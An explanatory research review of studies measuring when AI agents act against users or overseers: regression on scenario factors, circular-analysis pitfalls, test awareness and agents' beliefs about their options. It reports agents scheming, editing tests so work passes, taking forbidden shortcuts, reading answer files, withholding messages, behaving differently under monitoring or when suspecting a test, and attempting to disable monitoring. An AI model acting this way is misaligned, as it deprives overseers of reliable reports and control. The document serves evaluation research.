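For each run, the researchers set each factor at random, independently of the others. A threat was therefore no more likely to appear in runs without oversight than in runs with it, so the effects of threats and oversight can be separated. They left out the few combinations of factor and environment that made no sense. They collected 628,653 samples from 23 models, the newest of which were Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2.

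The study focuses on how behaviour changes with the scenario, just as identifying a reward function requires watching an agent in several environments. An overall rate of misconduct can be misleading. GPT-5's rate was 9% and Claude Opus 4.5's was 6%, but all 678 of GPT-5's cases came from one environment, where the model had to compile a review and could fail to flag a wrong automated decision. Järviniemi and colleagues say that confusion about the task may explain some of these cases. All of Opus 4.5's cases came from two other environments.

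### The logistic model

To measure the effect of each factor, the researchers use a logistic regression. It gives the probability of an unsanctioned act as

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12}))}},$$

where F₁ to F₁₂ are the factors, b is a baseline and each cᵢ is a fitted amount that depends on the value of factor i. When the researchers pool several models and environments, each pair of model and environment gets its own baseline, so a scenario in which every model misbehaves doesn't distort the estimated effects.

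Each effect is expressed as a factor that multiplies the odds. If a model acts against the user's wishes in 10% of runs, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 1.5 raises the rate to about 14%, and doing so again raises it to 20%. On this scale, a change from 1% to 2% is about as large as a change from 33% to 50%. The researchers prefer this to percentage points because a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger relative change than one from 50% to 54%.

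This formula is the softmax choice rule for two options at a temperature of 1, and the sum in its exponent is the utility gap between the unsanctioned act and the alternative. But a factor can raise that sum without changing what the agent wants, for example by changing what the agent expects the act to achieve or by bringing the act to its attention.

### Guarding against circular analysis

In most first versions of the environments, no model misbehaved. The researchers had to revise the scenarios until some models did, which creates a risk they call circular analysis.

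Suppose a coding agent edits tests in 5% of runs, whether or not it has a deadline. A researcher writes 100 scenarios with deadlines, runs each one once and keeps the five or so in which the agent edited a test. The researcher then reruns those scenarios without the deadline. The agent probably edits no tests this time, so the deadline seems to have caused the edits. New runs with the deadline would expose the mistake. But they wouldn't help if the researcher had also adjusted the wording until the agent edited tests with the deadline, because some of those adjustments might not have the same effect without it.

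Järviniemi and colleagues tested each revision of their scenarios on randomly chosen models and combinations of factors. They looked for changes that raised the average rate of misconduct across all combinations, so that no single combination, such as a threat without oversight, had an advantage. This makes comparisons between factors fairer, but it doesn't make the scenarios typical of real use, because the researchers still optimised them to produce misconduct.

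A later benchmark shows why the precaution matters. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents, including models as old as OpenAI's o1, on 400 scenarios. It found that giving an agent an explicit long-term goal did the most to increase scheming, meaning the secret pursuit of a goal the agent's users didn't share. But the benchmark kept only scenarios in which at least one of four models had schemed when given such a goal and a hint to pursue it. That selection alone would tend to make scheming drop when the goal is removed. The result agrees with *Propensity Inference* that goals matter, but the size of the effect is hard to trust.

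### What the factors explained

To compare the strategic factors with the rest, Järviniemi and colleagues fit the regression with no factors, with each group of six and with all twelve. They then calculate how much each set of factors improves the log-likelihood, which measures how well the regression predicts the data. If the strategic factors improve it by A, the non-strategic ones by B and all twelve by C, the strategic share is

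$$\frac{A - B + C}{2C}.$$

This is the average of the strategic factors' contribution when they enter the regression first, which is A, and when they enter last, which is C − B. If the improvements A, B and C are 60, 50 and 100, the share is 55%.

The strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of what the twelve factors explain overall, and for between 30% and 70% of it in most of the 17 models with enough data. The twelve factors together may explain only part of what drives the behaviour. The strategic share also depends on which factors were chosen, as UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges in its summary of the study. The grouping is debatable too. Telling a model to put business results first counts as a strategic factor, but a model that acts on this is also following an instruction. Moving that factor to the other group would lower the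 strategic share.

The largest individual effects came from goal instructions, goal conflict, and instructions about misalignment and independence. According to UK AISI's summary, goal instructions and goal conflict each multiplied the rate of unsanctioned behaviour by roughly 1.5, with the exact factor depending on how capable the models were. When each pair of model and environment was analysed separately, 92% of the clear effects of goal instructions or goal conflict were increases in unsanctioned behaviour. If these effects were quirks of particular scenarios, decreases should have been more common.

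Threats to the model and claims about who could read its reasoning had less consistent effects, and the effects of oversight were even less consistent. Ruan and colleagues found that some agents schemed more when they learned that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning. An evaluator therefore can't assume that an agent has nothing to hide if it ignores oversight, or that it will behave better if it reacts to oversight.

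Whether the act would work made little difference to the models' behavior. In the email scenario, the user's calendar could include a meeting with the recipient later that day, so holding the email back wouldn't keep the information from them. An agent that misbehaves to achieve some result should be less likely to do so when the act wouldn't achieve it. The small effect is some evidence that the models were responding more to prominent parts of the story than to the consequences of their acts.

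This evidence is weak, though. The researchers don't know whether the models understood that the act would fail. The clues were often subtle, while conflicts and threats could take up several paragraphs. The regression also assumes that each factor's effect doesn't depend on the others. If efficacy affects an agent's conduct only when its goals conflict with the user's, averaging over runs without a conflict makes the effect look smaller than it is in runs with one.

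In *Instrumental Choices*, by contrast, agents did respond to what a shortcut would achieve, perhaps because they could check with their own tools whether it would help. In two conditions where the rules allowed the shortcut, they took it in 17 of 210 runs when it helped to complete the task and in 1 of 210 when it didn't. Raising the stakes had no effect on how often they took a forbidden shortcut. The two studies don't contradict each other directly, since a permitted shortcut is not misconduct and the tasks were different.

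### Why the researchers do not infer misaligned values

The clearest trend in *Propensity Inference* was that more capable models reacted more strongly to goal conflict, although models varied a lot. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models in the chip-purchase scenario. They almost never failed to send the email when there was no conflict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 failed so often when there was one that their overall failure rates, across all versions of the scenario, were 53% and 59%.

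When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the models often asked the user for clarification before going ahead. Because the decision was urgent, asking counted as failing to send the email, so a model that asked could look like it was working against its user. The researchers think a sharper disagreement may just be a good reason to ask. An evaluator would make the same mistake with a coding agent by counting every run without a repair as misconduct, including runs in which the agent asked a person.

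Järviniemi and colleagues say their method describes behaviour and doesn't model the agents' beliefs, expectations or preferred outcomes, so they don't treat the results as direct evidence about misalignment. In its summary, UK AISI goes further and says the results support claims that earlier cases were "in part indicative of genuine misalignment". The paper's more limited claim, that strategic features of a scenario affect behaviour, seems better supported. A conflict of goals may make an agent work against people, but it may also draw the agent's attention to the chance to delete a message, as UK AISI notes.

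### When the agent suspects a test

An agent that thinks it is in a test may behave well to pass it, or treat the situation as a game with nothing at stake. Järviniemi and colleagues searched the models' reasoning where they could read it, and found that the Claude 4.5 models mentioned being tested most often. They then measured how the twelve factors affected these mentions. Goal conflict and threats changed the odds of a mention by a factor of two at most, and oversight and efficacy had about as much effect.

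An agent's suspicion that it is being evaluated complicates the main results, because the same factor can affect behaviour both directly and through that suspicion. Suppose a coding agent edits tests in 20% of runs when it thinks the work is real and in 5% when it suspects an evaluation. If a note about human review makes it suspicious in 50% of runs instead of 10%, its overall editing rate falls from 18.5% to 12.5%. An evaluator might conclude that review deters the agent, even though the note doesn't change its behaviour when it believes the work is real.

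The tag name "SCRATCHPAD_REASONING" had a small effect on behaviour among the most capable models. This fits a suspicion among researchers that models have learned to associate the name with safety tests, where it is unusually common.

Realistic tasks may make models less likely to suspect a test. In *Instrumental Choices*, a search of 1,680 transcripts found 11 clear cases of a model mentioning a test, and in 10 the model didn't take the shortcut. One Gemini run included "If I violate policy, I'd fail an alignment test." But such searches can't find suspicions that a model doesn't express, so a low count doesn't show that the models believed the tasks were real.

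*Instrumental Choices* also offers evidence on newer models, but its tasks, factors and definition of the behaviour differ from those in *Propensity Inference*, so it isn't a replication. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of all runs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro each did in about 17% of runs. It is too early to rank the models' preferences from these results, because zero cases in 168 runs per model is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%, and three of the seven tasks produced 85% of the cases.

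### Intended, actual and believed options

Each of these tests requires distinguishing three lists of options: what the designer meant the agent to be able to do, what it could actually do, and what it thought it could do. For a coding agent, these lists can differ in the following ways.

| Option | Intended | Exists | Believed | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask a person, through a tool the agent hasn't noticed | yes | yes | no | concluding that it dislikes asking |
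| Repair the program, although a needed library is missing | yes | no | at first | concluding that it prefers editing to repair |
| Read the expected answers in an unprotected file | no | yes | yes | leaving this out of the list of things it turned down |
| Switch off monitoring with a command that does nothing | no | no | yes | ignoring the attempt because it failed |

Designers can be wrong about which options their scenarios offer. Ruan and colleagues required every task in *SchemeArena* to be solvable without scheming, but people who checked 40 of the scenarios rated their solvability at only 2.7 out of 4. If some of the tasks have no honest solution, agents may scheme because they have no other way to complete them, just as agents in *Instrumental Choices* took more shortcuts when the official procedure was blocked.

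An agent's beliefs about its options also change during a run. A review of the transcripts in *Instrumental Choices* confirmed 83 cases in which the agent took a shortcut. In 74 of them, the agent had first tried the official procedure, apparently thinking it would work. An evaluator who looks only at the final act would miss that the agent first chose the honest option.

An agent can also misunderstand what an action means, even when it knows the action is available. Gerson and Aditya describe a game in which the model has to guess a secret number, but the program's source code reveals where the answer is stored. Some models read the answer file. The designers regarded this as cheating, but they note that nobody designing a sensible test would leave the answer there by accident, so a model could think the file was part of the puzzle. In that case, reading the file is weak evidence about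 whether the model would cheat a user.

The most dangerous mismatch occurs when an agent believes it is in a sealed test but can reach systems outside it. The agent may then do things it would refuse to do if it knew they had real effects. Any harm would be real, but the agent's actions would be poor evidence of how it ranks real harm. The designer's list of the agent's options would also be wrong, because it would include only simulated targets.

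An agent's beliefs about its options are harder to check than the options themselves. An evaluator can copy the run just before the crucial choice and ask the copy what it could do next, what would happen and whether any of it would be real. The original run continues without the question, so asking can't make that agent suspicious. The copy may deliberately leave out some options, so the evaluator should compare its answers with the log.
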